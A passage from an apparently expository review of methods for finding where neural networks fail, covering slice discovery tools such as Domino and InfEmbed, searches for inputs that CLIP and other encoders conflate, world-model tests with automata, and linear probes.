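To test such methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings, they made a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class. In others, they made the label correlate with another property, as when most pictures of birds also show sky. In the rest, they gave some of a subclass's examples the wrong label. Domino identified the known slice in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked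 the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

A method that misses the known slice in this test hasn't necessarily failed, because it may have found another weakness in the trained network. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated networks whose errors outside the known slice were random.

On rare and mislabelled slices of photographs, an average of 64% of the ten examples that Domino placed most confidently in a slice belonged to the known slice. This share, called precision-at-10, was about twice that of the next-best method. On correlation slices, using the cells of the confusion matrix as slices worked better, probably because the errors a correlation causes already make up most of a cell. If a network treats sky as evidence of a bird, most of its false "bird" answers will be for pictures of sky without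 birds.

### Properties that predict failure

Domino groups the examples first and then looks for what they share. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes Barlow, a method that starts with a list of properties and looks for those whose presence or absence predicts failure.

The properties are features taken from a separate network, a ResNet-50 made robust by training on images altered to fool it. Singla and colleagues chose a robust network because its features are easier to visualise. For each feature, Barlow shows the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the regions that activate it, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it.

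Barlow analyses one class at a time, taking either all images with a given label or all images that received a given answer. It measures how much each feature reveals about whether the diagnosed network got an image wrong (their mutual information), and keeps the top 20 features. It then fits a small decision tree, which splits the images by asking at each step whether one feature is above or below a threshold. Each resulting cluster C has an error rate and an error coverage:

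ER(C) = errors in C / images in C

EC(C) = errors in C / all errors

A cluster is worth reporting if its error rate is well above that of the whole class and it contains a substantial share of the errors. In one test, Singla and colleagues required the error rate to be more than 10 percentage points above the class's and the cluster to contain more than 20% of the errors. When they analysed an ordinary ResNet-50 by true label, trees with three levels of splits produced such a cluster for 90% of ImageNet's classes.

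The ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the training photographs labelled "purse". Singla and colleagues used training photographs because each class has about 1,300 of them, although a network's errors on these are a weaker guide to its errors on new images. One of the robust network's features appears to respond to buckles. The error rate was 41.8% among the photographs where this feature was weak, and they accounted for 64.1% of the errors. These figures imply that the feature was weak in about 47% of the purse photographs, and that the error rate among the rest was about 21%. So purses with a weak buckle feature were about twice as likely to be misclassified, but the network still recognised most of them.

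Barlow finds only correlations, and when its features come from a second network, they describe the images rather than the diagnosed network. Singla and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In the purse example, failures are more common when another network's buckle feature is weak, but this doesn't show that the diagnosed network has a buckle feature or that adding a buckle would correct an error.

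Singla and colleagues also asked 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft to use Barlow on the robust network itself, so the features belonged to the network under study. Ten participants could describe the features in both groups of images they saw, and the other four could do so for one group. One participant noticed that the network used the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas, which could be a conflation. The study did not check whether the participants' explanations of the failures were correct.

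### Errors with the same training examples behind them

Two errors can look alike and have different causes, or look different and have the same one. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group errors by the training examples that influenced them. Their method, InfEmbed, starts with influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example z would change if someone removed a training example z′ and retrained the network:

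I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which lists how the loss on z would change with a small change in each weight, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative value means that the training example increased the loss on z.

Listing the influence of every training example would take over a million numbers per test image for a network trained on ImageNet. InfEmbed instead approximates H⁻¹ and computes a short vector μ(z) for each example, usually 100 numbers long, so that the dot product μ(z′) · μ(z) approximates the influence of one example on the other. It then groups the test examples with K-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres and moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.

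Wang and colleagues show what this does in a simplified case that uses only the last layer's gradients and leaves out H. Two examples then tend to fall in the same slice if this product is high:

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × (h · h′)

The vector h is the network's last-layer representation, p lists the probabilities it assigns to each class, and y has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the two classes are husky and wolf, and four photographs have nearly the same representation, with small differences that change p. The table compares each photograph with one of a husky that the network classifies as a wolf with 90% confidence, for which y − p = (0.9, −0.9).

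| Compared photograph | y′ − p′ | (y − p) · (y′ − p′) |
|---|---|---|
| Another husky called a wolf | (0.9, −0.9) | 1.62 |
| A husky called a husky | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.18 |
| A wolf called a wolf | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.18 |
| A wolf called a husky | (−0.9, 0.9) | −1.62 |

InfEmbed therefore groups errors that go in the same direction. It also tends to separate the misclassified husky from the correctly classified wolf, even though the network represents them similarly and classifies both as wolves. So a slice shows which errors belong together, but not which correctly classified images the network confused them with.

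The training examples with the most harmful influence on a slice, called slice opponents, can include examples of the class that the network mistakes the slice for. Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a ResNet-18 with 69% accuracy on ImageNet and looked for slices of at least 25 images with an accuracy of 40% or less. They found 25 such slices, containing 954 images in total. One consisted mostly of sidewinders, a kind of snake, which the network often misclassified as horned vipers. Its strongest opponents were training photographs of horned vipers.

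Another slice contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its opponents came from several classes, but all showed a clock hand, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the network confuses clock hands with snakes. These errors would fall in many different cells of a confusion matrix. The shared clock hand is their interpretation of a few images, and they note that users must work out which feature of the opponents is responsible.

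InfEmbed can also find errors in the dataset. Wang and colleagues applied it to a language model that sorts news stories into four topics. One slice contained 139 stories, most of them labelled "science and technology", that the model mostly called "business". Many were about technology companies, so the labels may be wrong. In another slice, the model called all 45 business stories "world", perhaps because they mentioned countries. The 0% accuracy in this slice does not mean that the model fails on every business story that mentions a country. InfEmbed takes the errors into account when it forms the slices, so this may be the same problem as in the example of the zebras with people.

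### Which representation to cluster

Suppose a network represents only whether a photograph shows snow, and outputs "wolf" if it does, while CLIP represents both the animal and the snow. The misclassified huskies and the wolves in snow then form two separate clusters in CLIP's space, but a single cluster in the network's own space. We can use the clusters in CLIP's space to find what the errors have in common according to CLIP, and those in the network's space to find what the network merges.

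Many methods would miss that second result because they cluster one class at a time. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced, takes the images of one class, reduces the network's own representations to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence as a third number, and clusters the result. This can pick out the huskies that fail, but to find out what the network merges them with, we need to look for nearby images with other labels. (Researchers can also search for such pairs without using labels at all.)

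Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings by running the same Domino clustering step on each. For networks trained on photographs, CLIP embeddings worked as well as those from BiT, a large image model trained without captions. Precision-at-10 was nearly 15 percentage points higher with either than with the diagnosed network's own last-layer activations, though the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. In chest X-rays, too, the network's own activations did worst on rare and mislabelled slices but were competitive on correlation slices.

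Eyuboglu and colleagues explain the exception by noting that a network that relies on a correlated property probably represents it. Results may be poor elsewhere because the network doesn't represent the property that defines the slice. If training has merged a rare subclass with the rest of its class, the subclass forms no separate cluster in the network's own space, so clustering there will miss it, even though the merging may be what we want to diagnose. External embeddings have the same limitation, since clustering in CLIP's space can't separate examples that CLIP conflates.

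Yu and colleagues tested how much the choice among external embeddings matters. Their method links each example to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space and measures a slice's coherence by what they call manifold compactness:

MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i,j in S} q_ij

Here q_ij is 1 if example j is among the ten nearest neighbours of i, and 0 otherwise. The result is how many of an example's ten nearest neighbours also belong to the slice, on average. The method then searches for a slice of limited size with high loss and high compactness.

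They applied the method to a network that decides whether people in celebrity photographs have blond hair. The network was right about 76.4% of the blond people. Using embeddings from one version of CLIP, the method found a slice in which the network's accuracy was 33.8%, and a random sample from that slice showed only men. The network's accuracy was 29.3% in the slice found with another version of CLIP, and 32.8% in the slice found with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

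Each of the three embeddings led to a group on which the network did badly. The groups may not have contained the same people, even though the network's accuracy on them was similar. None of the embeddings came from the network being diagnosed, so the test doesn't show whether clustering in that network's own embedding space would have found the same weakness.

### Chest drains and ECG wires

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) clustered a network's own representations to investigate why networks that detect disease in chest X-rays work better for one sex than for the other. This gap persists even when the training data contain equal numbers of men and women. One of the diseases was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain. Earlier studies had found that networks use the drain as a sign of the disease.

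Olesen and colleagues added a layer that compresses the network's representation to 128 numbers, and trained it on the same task as the network so that it would keep what mattered for the network's answers. They clustered patients with and without the disease separately. They then ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's confidence and the true label, which is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for those without.

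A network that treats a drain as a sign of pneumothorax should do badly on patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, and on patients who have pneumothorax but no drain. The paper's text describes the opposite, with fewer drains than average in the worst slice of patients without pneumothorax and more in the worst slice of patients with it. This may be a writing error, but it leaves the case for the shortcut dependent on the tests that followed rather than on the slices.

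In those tests, the network was consistently more confident of pneumothorax when there was a drain, in both datasets, for both sexes, and for patients with and without the disease. Olesen and colleagues then compared how well the network ranked patients with pneumothorax above those without it in each sex. In one of the datasets, CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax had drains, but only 14.7% of the women. Performance differed significantly between the sexes with this natural imbalance (p < 0.001), but not when the test set had equal proportions of drains in men and women (p > 0.1).

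That is much better evidence than a shared property alone, which may not cause the errors. It doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, because a test can miss a small difference. The best and worst slices also differed in other illnesses, and Olesen and colleagues did not pursue that explanation.

For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they noticed the wires of heart monitors (ECG) in many of the images. They labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst slices:

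| Patients | Wires in the worst slice | Wires in the best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

We would expect this pattern if the network treats wires as a sign of atelectasis. However, the researchers did not repeat the balanced test for wires, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. They also labelled the images themselves, without medical expertise, though wires are easier to recognise than most medical findings.

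### Tests with known blind spots

Nobody has a complete list of the slices a real network fails on, so we can't tell how many a method missed or how many it reported wrongly. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to solve this problem. It generates simple pictures of shapes and trains a network to decide whether each contains a square. To create a blind spot, it mislabels all the training pictures that have a certain combination of properties, such as a square together with a circle. Plumb and colleagues checked that the networks were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost 0% accurate inside them.

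A slice counts as belonging to a blind spot if a large enough share of the slice's images lies inside the blind spot. A method has discovered a blind spot if the slices that belong to it together cover enough of it. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots that the method discovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of the method's slices that belong to no blind spot.

Wang and colleagues later ran five methods on a version of this test with fewer properties. One was Spotlight, which searches the network's representation space for a point surrounded by errors.

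| Method | Usual source of the representation | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | A separate robust network | 43% | 3% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 7% |
| Spotlight | The diagnosed network | 79% | 9% |
| PlaneSpot | The diagnosed network | 85% | 7% |
| InfEmbed | Gradients of the diagnosed network | 91% | 15% |

InfEmbed found the most blind spots but also returned the most false slices. Its 6-point lead over PlaneSpot in discovery rate is smaller than the 9-point uncertainty Wang and colleagues give for its score.

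The three methods that draw on the diagnosed network found more than the two that use another model. This seems to conflict with Eyuboglu and colleagues' comparison, in which external embeddings did better. The way SpotCheck creates its errors may explain the difference. The false labels train the network to classify pictures in the blind spot differently from other pictures, so its representation should distinguish the two. A network that fails because it has merged two kinds of picture lacks that distinction. SpotCheck's results may therefore be weak evidence of how well these methods find conflations that occur in the encoder.

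Two later studies used a public collection of Eyuboglu and colleagues' test settings. In 2023 Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino, and in 2025 Yu and colleagues compared their own method with Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot. The table gives the average precision-at-10 for photographs.

| Test and method | Rare slices | Correlation slices | Mislabelled slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: Domino | 40% | 45% | 60% |
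| 2023: InfEmbed | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| 2025: Domino | 53% | 36% | 52% |
| 2025: Manifold compactness | 61% | 47% | 61% |

InfEmbed and manifold compactness, the two newer methods, each beat Domino in a test run by the method's own inventors. Domino's scores differ by 8 to 13 points between the two tests, about as much as some of the gaps between Domino and the newer methods. These results therefore don't show which newer method is better.

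PlaneSpot, which did well on SpotCheck, came last in the 2025 comparison, with 18% on rare slices. In that comparison, it ran on CLIP embeddings, although Plumb and colleagues designed it for the network's own representations. Its low rank may be due to this change as well as to the harder images.

### From a slice to a correct hypothesis

A slice is only a set of examples, and someone still has to work out what they share. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do this correctly. Its 15 participants saw slices that Domino and PlaneSpot had found for a network that detects objects in everyday photographs, as well as random samples of the network's errors. For each group of up to 20 photographs, participants described where they thought the network underperformed, which produced 180 hypotheses in total.

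The researchers then checked each hypothesis on a new sample. If someone had written that the network misses stop signs in snow, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs of stop signs in snow and confirmed up to 40 of them by hand. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to a plain description of the object, and counted the hypothesis as correct if the gap exceeded a threshold. Those 100 photographs were probably typical and easy, which would make the gaps look larger. But this applies to hypotheses from every source, so it shouldn't much affect the comparison between sources.

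People were more likely to form correct hypotheses from the slices than from random errors, though they did not always succeed. Different people often formed different hypotheses about the same slice. Whether a hypothesis was correct had no significant relationship with how many photographs in the slice matched the person's description.

The last result undermines the common practice of judging these methods by whether the images in a slice look alike. We would expect this result from the zebra example. Every photograph in a slice may show a zebra with people, even though the network correctly classifies most other photographs of zebras with people. We can detect this only by looking at examples outside the slice.

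Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) build part of that check into *VISLIX*, a tool for networks that locate objects in images. It embeds each error together with the area around it, because the surroundings may explain the error. For example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the wider view shows that they were in the sidecar of a motorcycle. After clustering the errors into slices, the tool adds nearby correct detections to each slice before calculating how well the detector performs on it. If the detector usually succeeds on similar objects, the slice should no longer look like a complete failure.

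VISLIX also automates the explanations. GPT-3.5, a language model that was already old in 2025, sends up to ten rounds of questions about each error to a vision-language model and generates an explanation. The tool then summarises the explanations for the whole slice. Neither model receives the detector's activations, so the explanations are guesses based on the picture, much like those of the people in Johnson and colleagues' study. Users can test a guess by describing a new slice in words. The tool then finds matching examples and measures the detector's performance on them.

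## How are inputs found that a network cannot tell apart?

Researchers can search directly for two inputs that differ in meaning but that a network treats alike. This search doesn't need labels, and it shows which inputs the network confuses with each other. Grouping the network's errors usually doesn't reveal this.

### Erroneous agreement

If an image generator draws the same picture for "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", it got at least one caption wrong, because the picture can't match both. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, call this erroneous agreement.

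To apply the argument, we only need to know that the right outputs differ, not what they are. We can't use it to determine which of the two outputs is wrong, and it misses cases where a network gives two inputs different wrong outputs. Whether the right outputs differ also depends on the task. Tong and colleagues point out that "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion" might share a still picture but not a video.

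The researchers compared the CLIP embeddings of captions. Many image generators of the time began by encoding the caption with CLIP, so two captions with nearly the same embedding give the generator nearly the same numbers to work from. Comparing embeddings is also fast enough for large searches, whereas some of the models they tested needed over a minute to produce each output. A collection of 10,000 captions contains about 50 million pairs, but the search embeds each caption only once and compares each pair with a single dot product.

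The shortcut also weakens the argument, because nearly identical embeddings, unlike identical outputs, don't guarantee an error.

### From caption pairs to named patterns

MultiMon, a system built by Tong and colleagues, works in three steps. The first step uses a reference model, here the small language model DistilRoBERTa, to check whether two captions differ in meaning. MultiMon discards every pair whose DistilRoBERTa embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. From the rest, it keeps the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. The researchers set the threshold low to exclude paraphrases, but this also excludes many pairs that differ in meaning.

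In the second step, a language model reads the 150 pairs and describes general types of failure, such as CLIP giving similar embeddings to sentences with and without a negation. In the third step, a language model writes new pairs for each type, 82 per type in the main test. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

With GPT-4 as the language model, MultiMon found 14 patterns in two collections of captions, including negation, quantifiers, numbers, spatial relations and confusion about who does what. For 12 of the 14 patterns, at least half of the new pairs were successes. With an early version of Claude, it found 11 patterns, and with GPT-3.5 it found 8. The patterns also depended on the captions, since differences in number turned up in only one collection and differences in time only in the other.

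Earlier research had described some of CLIP's weaknesses, such as its insensitivity to word order, so the language models could have produced the patterns without using the 150 pairs. To test this, Tong and colleagues asked the models for patterns without showing them the pairs. The responses included only 2 of the 14 patterns, and an average of 29.3% of the new pairs written from the descriptions in those responses succeeded. Most of the patterns therefore came from the pairs.

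The researchers then checked whether similar embeddings led to wrong pictures. They gave each of 100 new pairs to one of four image generators (three versions of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney 5.1), chosen at random. Two of the researchers compared each picture with both captions and decided which it matched, if either, without knowing whether the pair came from MultiMon or from a baseline that started from random caption pairs. At least one picture was wrong for 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline's.

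In these judgements, the share of pairs with a wrong picture rose with CLIP similarity and jumped to 65% at 0.88, which is why the threshold was set there. A pair just above the threshold therefore has about a 35% chance of producing two correct pictures.

The gap between 80.0% and 20.5% shows that MultiMon finds captions that image generators get wrong. It is weaker evidence that CLIP's embeddings cause these errors, because a generator may draw negations and exact numbers badly even if its encoder represents them well. A further test doesn't settle which explanation is right. Tong and colleagues gave 27 captions to two generators that didn't rely on CLIP in the same way: DeepFloyd, which uses an encoder called T5, and DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary. Each failed on about 70% of them. The researchers suggest that different encoders fail in similar ways because of their training data.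 But these captions may just be hard to draw, and they came from the paper's figures, which illustrated failures.

Tong and colleagues also repeated the whole search on T5 and found eight patterns. They describe two of these, ambiguous pronouns and differences in time, as unique to T5, but differences in time also appear among the patterns they found for CLIP. A short name can evidently cover several kinds of pair, so we have to look at the pairs to know what an encoder conflates.

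### CLIP-blind pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies the same idea to images. Its reference model is DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, which may keep visual details that captions rarely mention. The researchers searched ImageNet and a collection of web images for what they call CLIP-blind pairs, which are image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

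They then looked at the pairs and wrote simple questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs of images and 300 questions. A vision-language model answers each question separately and gets credit for a pair only if both answers are correct.

If each question has two options, random guessing earns credit for 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of pairs. A model that can't tell the images apart does worse. If it answers "left" for both dogs, it gets one question right and one wrong, so its accuracy on single questions is 50% but its score for pairs is zero.

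People answered 95.7% of the single questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would have been right about both images in about 92% of the pairs (0.957²). Of the models tested around the end of 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. The open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, scored below chance.

We would expect scores below chance if CLIP gave both images nearly the same embedding, but a language model that always chose "left" regardless of the picture would also score below chance. The researchers swapped the answer options and changed their notation, and concluded that the language model did not cause the errors. Swapping the options rules out a bias toward whichever comes first, but not toward a particular word.

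GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, text and viewpoint. To test CLIP without a language model, the researchers collected 15 pairs of images for each pattern, with a description of each image, and checked whether CLIP matched both descriptions to the right images. OpenAI's CLIP succeeded on 19.3% of pairs, and the best of its larger successors on 39.3%. The researchers concluded that more data and larger networks helped with only two patterns, "color and appearance" and "state and condition".

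The scores for single patterns are too noisy to support strong conclusions. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting them individually, because one pair changes a pattern's score by 6.67 points. For example, *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested two versions of OpenAI's model that take images of different sizes. On colour and appearance, one version got 8 of the 15 pairs right and the other got 3.

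LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This led the researchers to try adding DINOv2's features to such models. With only nine patterns, though, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some patterns may also be difficult whichever encoder a model uses.

### How newer models do on such pairs

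By 2025, the best models scored much higher on MMVP. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports 70.7% each for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the better of two Seed1.5-VL versions, and 66.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because accuracy can be calculated on pairs or on single questions. *ESC* (2026) reports both. A model that answers 70.7% of single questions correctly may be right about both images in as few as 41% of pairs. The percentages in the Seed report all correspond to whole numbers of pairs (106, 104 and 100 out of 150). This suggests that they are scores for pairs, which would make the improvement since 2023 real, but the whole numbers could be a coincidence.

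The image pairs in MMVP were selected because one particular version of CLIP gave them similar embeddings, so higher scores on MMVP also don't mean that newer models conflate fewer images. A model with a different encoder may distinguish all of these pairs and still conflate others, and finding those would require a new search with that encoder.

Recent models can distinguish many images that CLIP represents as similar. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 800 questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures, and made a copy of each picture with one detail edited to change the right answer. The two versions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.95. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly for the original pictures. No model's accuracy differed by more than 6.3 percentage points between the originals and the copies, so Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking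 must have answered both versions correctly in at least 71% of pairs.

The researchers did not require the pictures in each pair to have low similarity under a reference model, so these are not CLIP-blind pairs in the original sense. They do show that a CLIP similarity of about 0.95 is not enough to predict failure. Accuracy also depends on how the pictures are presented. It fell from 88.8% to 34.1% when the researchers swapped one picture for the other partway through the model's reasoning.

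Some models still have difficulty with small visual differences. *OddGridBench* (2026) tests whether models notice slight differences in properties such as colour, rotation and position. The best model scored 68.07%, compared with 87.47% for people. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of human-like visual perception, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.7% on mirror images but 27.5% on counting. Neither benchmark starts from pairs that an encoder represents alike, so these errors may have causes other than conflation.

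### What the search assumes

A pair that passes both similarity tests doesn't always cause an error, so someone still has to test whether a model fails on it. In *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched a set of everyday photographs for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in CLIP and at most 0.55 in DINOv2. They took the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and wrote 800 questions about them. GPT-4V answered 74.5% correctly, including all the questions about shape but only 28% of those about orientation.

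The reference model may cause some false alarms. DINOv2 might place two photographs far apart because the lighting differs, while CLIP rightly represents them as similar for the task. People who write questions about the pairs can remove such cases, but they can't recover pairs that both models represent as similar, because the search has already discarded them. This risk is greater when the two models are related. Tong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT, a language model closely related to DistilRoBERTa, has trouble encoding negation. If DistilRoBERTa shares this weakness, MultiMon will discard some pairs that differ by a negation and that CLIP conflates.

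A fixed threshold for cosine similarity also means different things in different embedding spaces. Suppose that every embedding in one space is the sum of a vector m, which is the same for all inputs, and a vector d, which depends on the input. Let m have length 3, let d have length 1, and let the two be at right angles. For two inputs with specific parts d and d′, the cosine similarity is

(m + d) · (m + d′) / 10 = (9 + d · d′) / 10

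Two inputs whose specific parts are unrelated, with d · d′ = 0, then have a similarity of 0.9. If d · d′ is 0.55, the similarity is 0.955. If a second model represents the inputs by d and d′ alone, their similarity in that model is 0.55. A search with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.6 would flag the inputs as a pair that the first model merges and the second keeps apart, even though both models contain the same information about the difference.

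To avoid this mistake, researchers can compare each similarity with that of random pairs in the same space. They can also check the threshold against a model's outputs, as Tong and colleagues did for 0.88. Looking at the images, as was done for MMVP, confirms that they differ but doesn't show whether 0.95 is unusually high for CLIP.

Even when a pair does cause errors, it may be rare, because the search selects the most extreme pairs. However good the encoder is, MultiMon returns the 150 most similar pairs that pass the reference test. In a collection of 10,000 captions, these are 0.0003% of all pairs. They can show that an encoder conflates certain inputs, but estimating how often this happens requires a random sample of the inputs the model will receive.

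Some benchmarks select even more strongly. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, began with images that CLIP represented as similar and kept those on which GPT-4V had failed. GPT-4V's accuracy of 28.72% on their yes/no questions is therefore partly a result of how they built the test. (Models often described correctly what they had got wrong in a yes/no question, which suggests that the distinction was still available to them.)

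### When the right answer is known exactly

In some tasks, fixed rules determine whether two inputs are equivalent, so the search needs no reference model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models that predict sequences of moves, such as directions through a city. The rules of such a task form a finite automaton, which lists the states, the moves allowed in each state, and the state each move leads to. A taxi's state is its current intersection and its destination.

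A history is the sequence of moves so far. Two histories that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations, so a model should treat them alike. If two histories lead to different states and the automaton has no redundant states, the Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that at least one continuation is allowed after only one of them. A model that allows the same continuations after both histories is conflating the two states.

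Checking only the next move can miss that a model conflates two states. Suppose one sequence of moves ends one block west of a river, and another ends two blocks west of it. "East" is allowed after both, but "east, east" is allowed only after the second. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but if each column can hold 1,000 disks, its next move is valid in more than 99% of states.

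Vafa and colleagues instead test the shortest continuations that distinguish two states. They call these the boundary, and each one is allowed from the first state but breaks a rule at its last move from the second. Their main measure of distinction is

recall = boundary continuations the model allows after the first history but not the second / all boundary continuations

In practice, a model "allows" a continuation if it gives every move in the continuation a probability above 0.01. A second measure, compression precision, uses two histories that lead to the same state. Such histories should have no boundary, so a model scores lower if it allows a continuation after only one of them.

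The researchers trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

| Training routes | Valid next moves | Intersection found by a probe | Distinction recall | Compression precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 20% | 10% |
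| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 24% | 5% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 100% | 50% |

All three models appear to represent the map accurately by the first two measures. But the model trained on shortest routes reproduces only a fifth of the differences between states. The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly, but it often treats histories that lead to the same place as if they led to different places.

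Something other than conflation could also explain low recall. Shortest routes contain no detours, so a model trained only on them may give a legal but inefficient turn a probability below 0.01. The test then counts the turn as forbidden, even if the model represents the taxi's location correctly. The probe results are consistent with this, since a linear readout could usually recover the intersection.

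The weakness has practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves with random legal turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of its moves.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fully determined the seating, but its distinction recall was 56% and its compression precision 21%. Such tests require complete rules for what counts as the same state, so they can't replace a reference model for ordinary photographs.

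Training a model to recognise equivalent histories can also make it confuse different ones. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained to predict one move ahead with models trained to predict several. Its simplest example has two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A model trained to predict one step learns that A leads to C. If it must also predict the position two steps ahead, training strengthens the link from A to any position that leads to E. Both C and D lead to E, so the model also learns a link from A to D, even though that step never occurs in the data.

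Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect in transformers trained on random networks of 100 points. They compared the models' representations of histories that shared a goal. Training on four moves instead of one raised the average cosine similarity from 0.29 to 0.44 for histories with the same next position, as desired, but also from 0.11 to 0.30 for histories with different next positions. A general rise in similarity explains little of the increase, because the similarity for random pairs rose only from 0.01 to 0.08. On networks that resembled street maps, the similarity for histories with different next positions rose only from 0.09 to 0.12.

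## Is the distinction missing, or present and unused?

When a network treats two inputs alike, its representations may still distinguish them. Researchers usually test this by training a probe on the representations and comparing its predictions with the network's.

### How a probe works

Suppose that a network calls many huskies wolves, and we want to know whether its last layer distinguishes the two animals. We run the network on labelled photographs of both and record the representation h of each photograph. The network's weights stay fixed, so researchers call the representations frozen. We then look for weights w and a constant b that make

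p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

close to 1 for huskies and close to 0 for wolves. Finally, we test the probe on new photographs, including some that the network got wrong.

The probe has to be tested on photographs it wasn't trained on. ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe trained on only 100 photographs can almost always reproduce their labels, even if the labels are random. The test also has to include wolves, because a probe that always answered "husky" would be right about every husky that the network misclassified.

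If the probe does well on both animals, the representations contain something that separates them. But if most of the huskies are on grass and most of the wolves are in snow, the probe may be using the background. We need photographs of both animals in both settings to find out.

We learn less from a probe that fails, because the representation may contain the distinction in a form the probe is too simple to detect. Suppose two huskies have the representations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two wolves have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can classify more than three of the four correctly. But a probe that multiplies the two numbers can classify all four, because the product is 1 for huskies and −1 for wolves.

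### Probes that learn the task themselves

A more powerful probe could find such a distinction, but it might compute the distinction itself when the network never did. Even a probe trained on raw pixels could learn to tell huskies from wolves, but that wouldn't show that the pixels represent species.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied language models, where a typical probe predicts a word's part of speech from its representation. Their control task assigns each word a random class and keeps that class the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only do well by memorising which class goes with each word. The probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task is its selectivity. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task, the 97% is weak evidence that the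 language model represents part of speech. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task would provide better evidence.

The check only works if the same items appear in both training and testing, as words do. If we gave every photograph a random label, no probe, however powerful, could predict the labels of new photographs. For the huskies, we could instead give each dog a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same dogs.

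### One encoder with two readouts

Researchers can also compare two finished systems that share an encoder. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, did this with CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 vision-language model built on CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA-1.5's developers froze the encoder's weights while training the rest, so both systems process a picture identically up to the encoder's output.

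The encoder cuts a picture into 576 patches and produces a vector for each, called a patch token. It also produces one summary token for the whole picture. CLIP compares only the summary token with the caption. LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch tokens through a small network and on to a language model.

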